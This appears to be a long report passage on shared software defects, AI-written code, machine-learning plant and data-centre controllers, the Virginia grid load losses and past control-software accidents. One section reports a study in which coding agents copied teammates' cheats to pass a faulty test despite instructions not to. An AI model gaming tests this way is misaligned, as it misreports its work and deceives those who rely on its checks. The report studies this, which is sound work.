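Shared misconceptions also make AI a weaker reviewer of AI-written code. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it overrated the less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Suppose AI-written code contains 1,000 defects and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving 100. But if 200 of the defects come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it may catch none of those and 90% of the other 800. That leaves 280 defects, and the 200 from the shared misunderstanding are the most likely to exist in other companies' code too.

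Reading each other's work can also lead agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only code that cheated could pass it. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report an impossible task. They could read a file of their teammates' earlier work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

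Review did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the file also cheated. Cheating could therefore spread at a company even if its reviewer catches nearly all bad code, as long as other agents can read the rejected code. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one unlabeled cheat in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings.

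These experiments don't show that honest mistakes spread in the same way. Copying the cheat got an agent past a test it couldn't otherwise pass, while copying a leap-year fault gains it nothing. Vaid gives two possible explanations for the copying. Agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission to break a rule, which would tell us little about honest mistakes. Or they may have copied a method that seemed to work, in which case they might copy a hidden defect along with it. When Vaid changed only the label, fewer agents copied the cheat if it was labelled as rejected, but most still did, so both explanations may be partly right.

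The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. An experiment more relevant to accidents would add code to the shared file that passes every test but contains an ordinary bug, and count how many agents reproduce the bug.

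### Could AI make code more varied?

AI also makes variety cheaper, since most companies could not afford to pay three teams to write the same program, but a coding agent can write three versions at little cost. In Ron and colleagues' test, single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while groups of three programs that voted failed on an average of 131. No group failed on more than 419 inputs per million, but the worst single program failed on 10,469.

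The voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the worst group. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models reduced the overlap more than mixing programming languages did, and that asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

Companies would have to choose this variety, and most have little reason to. Each of the 50 banks wants a date routine that works, and benefits little if that routine differs from its competitors'.

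One advantage of shared mistakes is that engineers may need to discover each one only once. A model's developer can then stop the model from repeating it. For example, *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring a model while it writes code to prevent it from inventing package names.

That would protect new code, but the 30 banks would still be running their old routines, and each would have to find and repair its own. AI agents could speed up the search. A bank in Auckland would reach February 29 about 18 hours before one in New York, so the New York bank might have time to find the fault but not to test the repair properly. If every bank's agent wrote the same faulty repair, the banks would share a new defect.

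### Measuring shared faults in deployed code

Researchers could apply Knight and Leveson's method to software that organizations already use. They would choose a task for which hundreds of organizations have written their own code, such as calculating the date a payment is due, and exclude organizations that rely on the same package for it. They would then run every version on the same million inputs, including leap days, blank fields and extreme values, and count how often versions from unrelated organizations fail on the same input.

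Comparing pairs of AI-written programs with pairs of human-written ones would show whether AI has increased the overlap in failures. Researchers could also compare pairs from the same model with pairs from different models, which would show how much companies could reduce the overlap by using different models. They would also need to record whether each input that triggers a failure reaches every organization at once, as a date does, or one organization at a time, as the name O'Brien does.

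A large overlap in failures would be easy to detect. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and a tenth of each program's failures are shared. A million inputs would produce about ten joint failures, while programs that fail independently would produce an average of 0.01.

Showing that programs are independent enough for a critical system is much harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such systems need. If each program failed on only one input in ten million, a test with a million inputs would probably produce no failures, and researchers couldn't tell from it whether the programs shared a fault.

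## What machine-learning controllers do in plants, grids and data centers

The best-documented machine-learning controllers run cooling systems and a distillation column, within limits set by people and with ordinary controls ready to take over. Over the next few years, one of them looks less likely to cause a large accident than a software update does. But these safeguards can fail, and in Virginia ordinary automation has already caused dozens of sites to react to one disturbance in the same way at once.

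### Control without machine learning

Most industrial controllers use fixed feedback rules, like the boiler rule that opened the fuel valve further when the pressure fell below its set point. A large plant has many such feedback loops, and each needs a set point. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that most chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, choose these set points with a fixed list of rules. One rule might start a second chiller whenever demand for cooling passes a certain level. It is hard to write rules that save energy in every combination of weather and demand.

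Model predictive control is more flexible. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the plant, and the controller uses it to predict what would happen over the next few hours under different plans. It carries out the first step of the best plan, takes new measurements and plans again. But somebody has to build, test and maintain a detailed model for each building.

### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions earn a high score, called a reward. Luo and colleagues at Google, its AI company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested such a controller on the cooling systems of two sites. The controller earned a higher reward when the cooling systems used less energy.

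Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and evaluates up to 100,000 combinations of actions, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's records, predict how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break a limit in the next 15 minutes. The controller uses disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty and adds it to the predictions, which makes uncertain options score worse.

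The table shows how this works with invented numbers and a rule that the water must not get warmer than 45°F (about 7°C).

| Option | Predicted power | Predicted peak water temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 kW | 44.0 ± 0.3°F | allowed, counts as 305 kW |
| B | 280 ± 10 kW | 44.5 ± 0.4°F | chosen, counts as 290 kW |
| C | 260 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.6°F | rejected, because it counts as 45.4°F |
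| D | 270 ± 40 kW | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | allowed, counts as 310 kW |

About 5% of the time, the controller explores instead. It then favors options that are uncertain but might turn out well, such as D, though it still rejects C. The networks retrain every day on the results. Exploring is fairly safe when a mistake only makes an office stuffy, but it would be much riskier in a chemical reactor.

### What the training data leave out

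At first, the networks in Luo and colleagues' test learned to ignore the controller's actions. They had been trained on less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant. If a plant always runs two pumps, its records can't show what would happen with one. The networks could still predict energy use well from the weather and cooling demand, so the usual accuracy tests didn't reveal the problem.

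The researchers found the problem by using the networks to predict the effect of changing one setting, then comparing the predictions with what engineers expected. To fix it, they chose the networks' inputs more carefully. They also trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Plants also change after the controller's model is trained. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, until somebody cleans it and its efficiency jumps. Temperature sensors' readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Retraining the model daily helps, but each day adds only about 300 examples.

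The uncertainty estimate offers some protection in unfamiliar conditions, because the networks may disagree. However, all ten have the same design and learn from the same records, so they could also make the same mistake, like the coding agents that failed on identical inputs. If the chemical works that trained its pump controller on two mild summers used such a system, it might get no warning in a hot summer.

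### Advice, set points and direct control

A controller's mistakes matter more if it can carry out its own decisions. Some systems only advise an operator, who can ignore them. Others change set points, and ordinary controllers then adjust the equipment to match. In direct actuation, the learned system itself sends commands to valves and motors.

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built an AI system that recommended ways to save energy on data-center cooling. Operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked for more automation, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). By 2018, the AI was sending actions directly to several data centers, where a local control system checked them and carried them out. The energy savings, measured against past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30%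 nine months later.

Luo and colleagues then adapted the method for commercial buildings. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily for about three months. The learned controller used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy demand, perhaps because the controller has few options when equipment is running near its maximum.

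*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout. It also does not count Google's data-center system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one by describing their own method as reinforcement learning and as similar to the one in Google's data centers. Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning makes little difference to safety, because either way the controller relies on predictions it learned from data.

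The best-known case of direct control is a distillation column in Japan that ENEOS Materials uses to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in temperature, heat and the composition of the incoming material affect the product, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's maker, Yokogawa. In an initial test, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a break, which Yokogawa (2022) announced as a world first. ENEOS formally adopted the AI after a trial lasting almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023).

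The controller is still in routine use at the plant, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Several years of use is good evidence that learned control can work on real chemical equipment. But this report comes from the company that sells the controller, and one column is weak evidence about other plants.

Grid operators seem more cautious. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and of real-time recommendations to human operators. Unlike the model in Gartner's example, a system like that could not cut off whole regions by itself, but it could contribute to a blackout if an operator followed bad advice in a hurry.

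| System | Authority | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | advice | data-center cooling |
| Google, 2018 | actions sent to a local control system | several data centers |
| Google and Trane | set points, and turning equipment on or off | two sites, about three months each |
| Yokogawa and ENEOS | direct control | one distillation column, for several years |
| ERCOT | advice | forecasting and real-time grid operation |

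These examples can't show how common each level of authority is. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. In the examples that CISA and its partner agencies give for industrial sites, AI mostly detects faults, predicts when maintenance is needed and advises operators. Some local controllers also run small models that balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state.

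That may change without a plant's managers deciding it should, because suppliers are building AI into industrial devices. CISA advises buyers to require suppliers to disclose these features and let the operator turn them off.

### The layers of protection

The simplest protection is to limit what the controller can set. At one of the Trane sites, the controller could set the chilled water temperature only between 40°F and 52°F. Google kept its AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Google also checked every action twice, first against a list of limits in the AI system and then against the data center's own limits.

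If the AI breaks a limit, ordinary control takes over. Gamble and Gao describe a gradual handover, which avoids sudden changes to the equipment. At the Trane sites, the old rules also took over if the AI couldn't find an acceptable action. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on.

A hazardous plant also needs an independent safety layer, like the boiler's second pressure sensor and fuel shut-off valve. The international standard IEC 61508 sets out how to design and test such systems and grades them by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. At level 3, a system that rarely has to act fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 of the times the plant needs it.

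Even a very reliable safety layer gives less protection if the main controller fails more often. Suppose the layer fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If an ordinary controller lets a reactor overheat once every ten years, the controller and the layer will fail together about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller lets it overheat once a year, that rises to about once in 1,000 years.

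### A cooling controller with a stuck sensor

Luo and colleagues found that some sensors had stuck on one reading and that their controller had learned to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. The limit of 45°F applied to the main water pipe, where the sensor read 2°F lower than the one in the chiller. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and the pipe sensor would still read 45°F.

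This saved energy, and it did no harm if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the main sensor was wrong, the water was actually 2°F too warm.

A stuck sensor could turn the same kind of correction into a serious fault. In a hypothetical data center, a controller is designed to keep the water as warm as its 45°F limit allows. Every five minutes, it raises the chiller's set point by the difference between 45°F and the reading in the main pipe. The highest permitted setting is 52°F, and the water reaches each new set point within five minutes. At noon, the main sensor sticks at 43°F.

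| Time | Chiller set point | Actual water temperature | Main sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 45°F | 43°F | 43°F |
| 12:05 | 47°F | 45°F | 43°F |
| 12:10 | 49°F | 47°F | 43°F |
| 12:15 | 51°F | 49°F | 43°F |
| 12:20 | 52°F | 51°F | 43°F |
| 12:25 | 52°F | 52°F | 43°F |

By 12:25 the water is 7°F above the limit, and only the cap on the set point has kept it from getting warmer. The automatic fallback has not taken over because it relies on the same sensor, whose readings are still within the limit. A second check by the local control system would miss the problem for the same reason.

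Suppose the software also raises an alarm when any sensor's reading hasn't changed for 30 minutes. The alarm goes off at 12:30, and an operator switches to the old rules. The water cools again if those rules use a fixed set point of 44°F, but switching makes no difference if they adjust the set point using the main sensor.

If nobody responds to the alarm, the servers heat up until a separate sensor in the server room triggers a shutdown. The shutdown works because this sensor does not depend on the main pipe. The data center's customers lose service, but the hardware survives.

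An ordinary feedback controller could make the same mistake, since it would also keep trying to close a gap that never closes. But an engineer can use a simple formula to work out how that controller will respond to a stuck sensor. With a learned controller, the engineer would have to test many combinations of faults and operating conditions, and might miss a dangerous one.

A common way to handle a missing measurement is to reuse an earlier reading, which can briefly have the same effect as a stuck sensor. The software in Luo and colleagues' test could do this for short gaps. That is sensible for a few minutes, but a long gap filled this way would look just like a stuck sensor.

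### How the protection can fail

People can set the limits wrongly. In Luo and colleagues' test, the AI controller had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results. The building managers had never had to write their limits down so precisely. Some combinations of limits ruled out every possible action, and others stopped the AI from doing things that the old controller did safely.

Those mistakes were on the cautious side, but the researchers also found sensors that used different units from the limits. If a limit is 45°F and the sensor reports Celsius, the controller could let the water reach 45°C (113°F) before detecting a violation.

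Operators may also ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose an AI system checks a plant every five minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, or about 1,050 times a year. If the plant has two real faults a year and the system detects both, only about one alarm in 500 is real. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, and warns that false alarms distract people and can lead them to make more mistakes.

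Handing control back to people works only if they can still run the plant. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills. Regular drills without the AI would help them keep those skills, though the plant would lose some of the AI's savings during each drill.

All of these failures can happen at a single plant. A much larger accident could follow if many sites responded to the same event in the same way, which has already happened without machine learning.

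### The Virginia load loss of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then automatically reconnected it several times in case the fault was temporary. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

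Many of the area's data centers had equipment that counted such dips and, typically, switched the data center to backup power after three within a minute, until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at once. In total the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, roughly the output of a very large nuclear reactor. Most of it did not return for hours.

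When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. After 60 data centers in Virginia dropped off the grid, operators had to bring the voltage back to normal, but NERC found that neither the frequency nor the voltage had risen enough to threaten the grid's reliability. The title of Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* is more alarming than those findings support. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centers grew.

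The line's equipment and the data centers' equipment both worked as designed. The trouble came from their interaction, as Perrow would have expected in a tightly coupled system. It was also hard for data center operators to notice because, as Power Magazine points out, nothing that happened on the grid would appear as a problem in a data center's own records.

More varied settings would have reduced the loss. If the 1,260 MW had been split equally among data centers that switched after three, four and five dips, the grid would have lost 840 MW in two steps about five seconds apart, instead of 1,260 MW in one. The data centers set to switch after five dips would have stayed connected, because no minute of the event contained more than four.

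The rule in Virginia was short and readable, yet grid operators did not anticipate its effect. The effects of learned controllers would be harder to anticipate because their thresholds are not written down anywhere. If one supplier trained the controllers at 60 sites on similar data, they might all respond in the same way to a voltage dip that was missing from the data, and nobody could discover this by comparing their settings.

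### A larger repeat in 2026

On July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia left the grid again, this time on a larger scale. A conductor on another line came loose, apparently because improperly tightened bolts had let a connection overheat, and the data centers left as the line's equipment tried to reconnect it. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, says the first 2,970 MW to leave caused the voltage to rise, which made another 1,099 MW leave. *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented alongside Wharton (2026), includes a timeline from the local utility, Dominion, that shows the second group leaving about a minute after the first.

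Demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, across PJM's grid and by 22% in Dominion's area. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30. Neither event came close to causing a large loss.

A future event could be bigger. Dominion puts the maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main data center clusters at about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW. If one fault disconnected both clusters at their maximum, the grid would lose about 6,400 MW of demand.

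NERC published its review of the first event 18 months before the second. It recommended, among other things, that grid companies study how much demand a fault could disconnect and account for this when setting up automatic reconnection. In July 2026, six days before the second event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit its first standards for data centers and similar users by December 31. PJM doesn't expect the minimum requirements for staying connected through a brief disturbance until 2027.

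### What officials advise

In December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend keeping a person involved in important decisions and limiting how far AI controls equipment on its own. They advise operators to define in advance when an AI system must give way to ordinary automation or manual control, and to test the system away from the live plant before using it there. They also recommend monitoring for drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data.

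The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can make things up. The agencies also warn that linking automated actions more tightly could increase the risk of cascading failures, which is close to Perrow's argument.

This advice is sensible, but the guidance is voluntary. It also notes that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial equipment, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for such equipment. An independent safety layer that doesn't use AI avoids much of this problem, because engineers can certify that layer without certifying the learned controller.

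Human approval can't prevent every failure either. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert requiring grid companies to take seven actions to address risks from data centers and similar users. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) explains that NERC had seen sudden drops in demand and large oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Protection against such fast events has to be automatic. The alert and the coming standards cover data centers as users of electricity, so they don't limit what AI may do in a control room.

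### The accident record so far

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report an accident. Luo and colleagues' controller broke its limits about as often as the ordinary rule-based controller did, and some of those violations happened because people had set the limits too tight. These results are encouraging, but they come from teams that built the controllers and watched them closely, and companies that install such controllers once they are common may watch them less.

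A clean record would be weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents, as the space shuttle's 24 safe flights were. If 1,000 learned controllers ran for a year without a serious accident, the true rate of such accidents could still be high enough to cause about 300 a year once 100,000 controllers were in use. Controllers with more authority over more dangerous equipment might also have a higher rate than those in the record.

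Near misses would provide evidence sooner than disasters. Each time a learned controller hands back to ordinary control, or an independent safety layer has to act, operators learn something about how often the learned controller fails. CISA recommends logging an AI system's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If operators kept such logs and shared the results, researchers could compare learned controllers with ordinary ones.

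## What past control-software failures destroyed and whom they killed

Learned controllers have not been in use long enough to show how bad their accidents can get, but ordinary control software has a record of about 40 years. Its worst known accidents killed hundreds of people. In most of them, somebody knew about the fault beforehand or could have found it with a simple test, and no separate safeguard caught it.

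### Radiation overdoses in North America and Panama

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. Without the target in place, the strong beam would give a patient a massive overdose. Earlier models prevented this with hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that block the beam unless the parts are in place. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied mostly on software instead.

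The Therac-25's software had race conditions, the kind of timing defect that took down AWS in 2025. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam with the target out of the way. Hospitals in the US and Canada had only 11 of the machines, according to the computer scientist Dror Feitelson. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of the patients died from them. The older Therac-20 had one of the same defects, but its interlocks shut off the beam, so its operators saw only blown fuses.

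The planning software at Panama's National Oncology Institute calculated the wrong treatment times for a radiotherapy machine that itself worked properly. Doctors used blocks to shield healthy tissue from the beam, and the software accepted at most four. In August 2000 a doctor wanted five, so the physicists traced the outlines of all the blocks as if they were one. The software accepted this and displayed a normal-looking diagram, but it doubled the treatment time if the physicists traced the inner and outer outlines in the same direction (Borrás, 2006, *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*).

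The hospital adopted the new method without calculating a treatment time by hand or measuring the dose in a tank of water, according to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Either check would have exposed the error. Staff identified 28 overdosed patients in March 2001. By September 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the radiation. A court sentenced two of the physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed.

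### The Patriot clock error

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery was defending an air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. To track an incoming missile, its computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that area. The prediction depended on the computer's measure of time, so a timing error would make it search in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal. The computer could store only 24 bits of it, so it used about 0.0999999046 instead. The error in each tenth of a second was therefore:

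0.1 − 0.0999999046 = 0.0000000954 seconds

An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so 100 hours contain 3.6 million:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

Iraq's Scud missiles flew at roughly 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters per second, so they traveled about 575 meters in 0.343 seconds. The table shows the figures in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Its distances are somewhat larger because they correspond to a speed of about 2,000 meters per second.

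| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the system had run for about 20 hours, its search area had shifted too far for it to track a Scud. On February 25, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to engage a Scud that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

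The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army received Israeli data on February 11 showing the shift after eight hours. Ten days later it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

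The Patriot battery might not have prevented the 28 deaths even without the defect. Critics such as the physicist Theodore Postol have argued that Patriots destroyed few of the Scuds they engaged.

### A backup with the same defect

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Nobody was hurt, but a widely repeated estimate puts the loss at about $370 million.

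Much of Ariane 5's guidance software came from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

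This was a common-cause failure. According to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the designers had prepared only for random hardware faults, which an identical backup can handle.

The routine had no purpose after liftoff, and the engineers had kept it because it worked on Ariane 4. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that path. The inquiry found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the fault.

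### The 2003 Northeast blackout

On August 14, 2003, alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled at about 14:14. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), nothing warned the operators that the alarms had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was fine. The server running the alarms failed at 14:41, and the backup server that took over the stalled program failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

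Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each shutdown pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other grid companies phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the warnings because their own information was out of date. Soon after 16:00 the failure spread across parts of eight states and Ontario, cutting power to an area with about 50 million people. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

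FirstEnergy knew its alarm software was unreliable, since it had failed before and the company had already decided to replace it. According to The Register (2004), engineers identified the exact defect, a race condition, about eight weeks after the blackout. They had to search about a million lines of code and deliberately slow the program down to reproduce the stall.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated how many people the blackout killed in New York City by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from the weather, the season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, about 90 extra deaths in total. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including stopped elevators, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

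Official counts tend to miss deaths from power outages. Spain confirmed seven after the April 2025 blackout, which began with excessive voltage rather than a known software defect. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days (plausible range 28 to 300). An earlier estimate by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, was 147, but its range included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase over the full week, possibly because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

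### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air plane took off with a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew landed safely, and Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit seems to have been crucial to saving the plane. The next day, the same plane crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS reacted to another bad sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

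MCAS did roughly what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design rested on bad assumptions. Boeing hadn't told pilots that MCAS existed, yet expected them to recognize the problem and respond within seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the planes kept flying until the second crash.

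Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the MAX could return to service, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. One investigator said that removing any one of the nine would have prevented the crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). This makes it hard to say how many of the 346 deaths software caused.

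### Optus and Airbus in 2025

On September 18, 2025, the Australian phone company Optus upgraded a firewall, and hundreds of emergency calls failed in several states and territories over about 13 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's monitoring raised no alarm. Phones should switch to a rival network when their own can't carry an emergency call, but many didn't because the Optus network still appeared to be available. Early reports linked four deaths to the failure, though police soon said one of them was probably unrelated.

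Six weeks later, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude on a flight from Mexico, and at least 15 people went to the hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On November 28 it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. Most needed only to have the previous software version restored, which took a few hours per plane.

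### Driving systems

Cars controlled by learned software have already killed people. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path.

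Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving and programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. The car therefore depended on the human safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the driver was looking at a phone.

A fail-safe can also do harm if the software classifies the situation incorrectly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software incorrectly identified the point of impact. The car then started to pull over, normally a safe response, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

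Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In 2024, US regulators reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. The regulators opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 driverless cars after some had passed stopped school buses.

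These cases don't show that machine-learned driving systems are worse than human drivers. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. Road accidents usually kill one or two people at a time, so a bad driving system could kill hundreds over several years without a single large accident.

### Why one update reaches a whole fleet

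Every copy of a program has the same design defects from the first day, whereas mechanical parts wear out at different times. Manufacturers also have good reason to keep all their vehicles on one version, which is cheaper to test, certify and repair than 50. When cars download updates automatically, a manufacturer can change the software in two million of them with one decision.

Machines that share a defect can fail at different times. Every 737 MAX had MCAS, but the software became dangerous only when a sensor failed, and the two crashes came more than four months apart. Regulators had time to ground the fleet after the first crash but didn't.

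The same uniformity helps with repairs. Airlines fixed most of the affected A320s within days because the same change worked on nearly all of them. But the Patriot's corrected software had to travel to Saudi Arabia by air and road, and arrived a day late.

### What the cases have in common

| Accident | What the software did | Toll | Safeguard that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | missed an operator's correction | six overdoses, at least three deaths | hardware interlocks |
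| Patriot, 1991 | let its clock drift | 28 deaths | a clear instruction to restart |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | shut down over a number that was too large | about $370 million | a backup with different software |
| Panama, 2000–2001 | doubled treatment times | 28 overdoses, at least 18 deaths | a calculation by hand |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | stopped raising alarms | about 90 deaths in New York City, $4–10 billion | a warning that the alarms had stopped |
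| Uber, 2018 | failed to predict a pedestrian's path | one death | the car's own emergency braking |
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | acted on a faulty sensor | 346 deaths, more than $20 billion in costs to Boeing | a second sensor, and pilots who knew about MCAS |
| Optus, 2025 | blocked emergency calls | probably up to three deaths | an alarm for failed emergency calls |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | acted on corrupted data | at least 15 people in the hospital | protection against corrupted data |

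Only the blackout and the 737 MAX crashes were large losses. Both killed more than 50 people and cost more than $1 billion, while the other accidents passed neither threshold. The CrowdStrike outage was very costly but caused no confirmed deaths. Control software moves physical equipment or supports essential services, so its worst failures are more likely to kill people than a crashed office computer is.

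The Patriot fault was known before it killed anyone, and the 737 MAX fault was known before the second crash. Simple tests would have exposed the faults in Panama and Ariane 5. The blackout's race condition is the best example of a defect that was hard to find, but FirstEnergy could have prepared for an alarm failure without knowing what would cause it.

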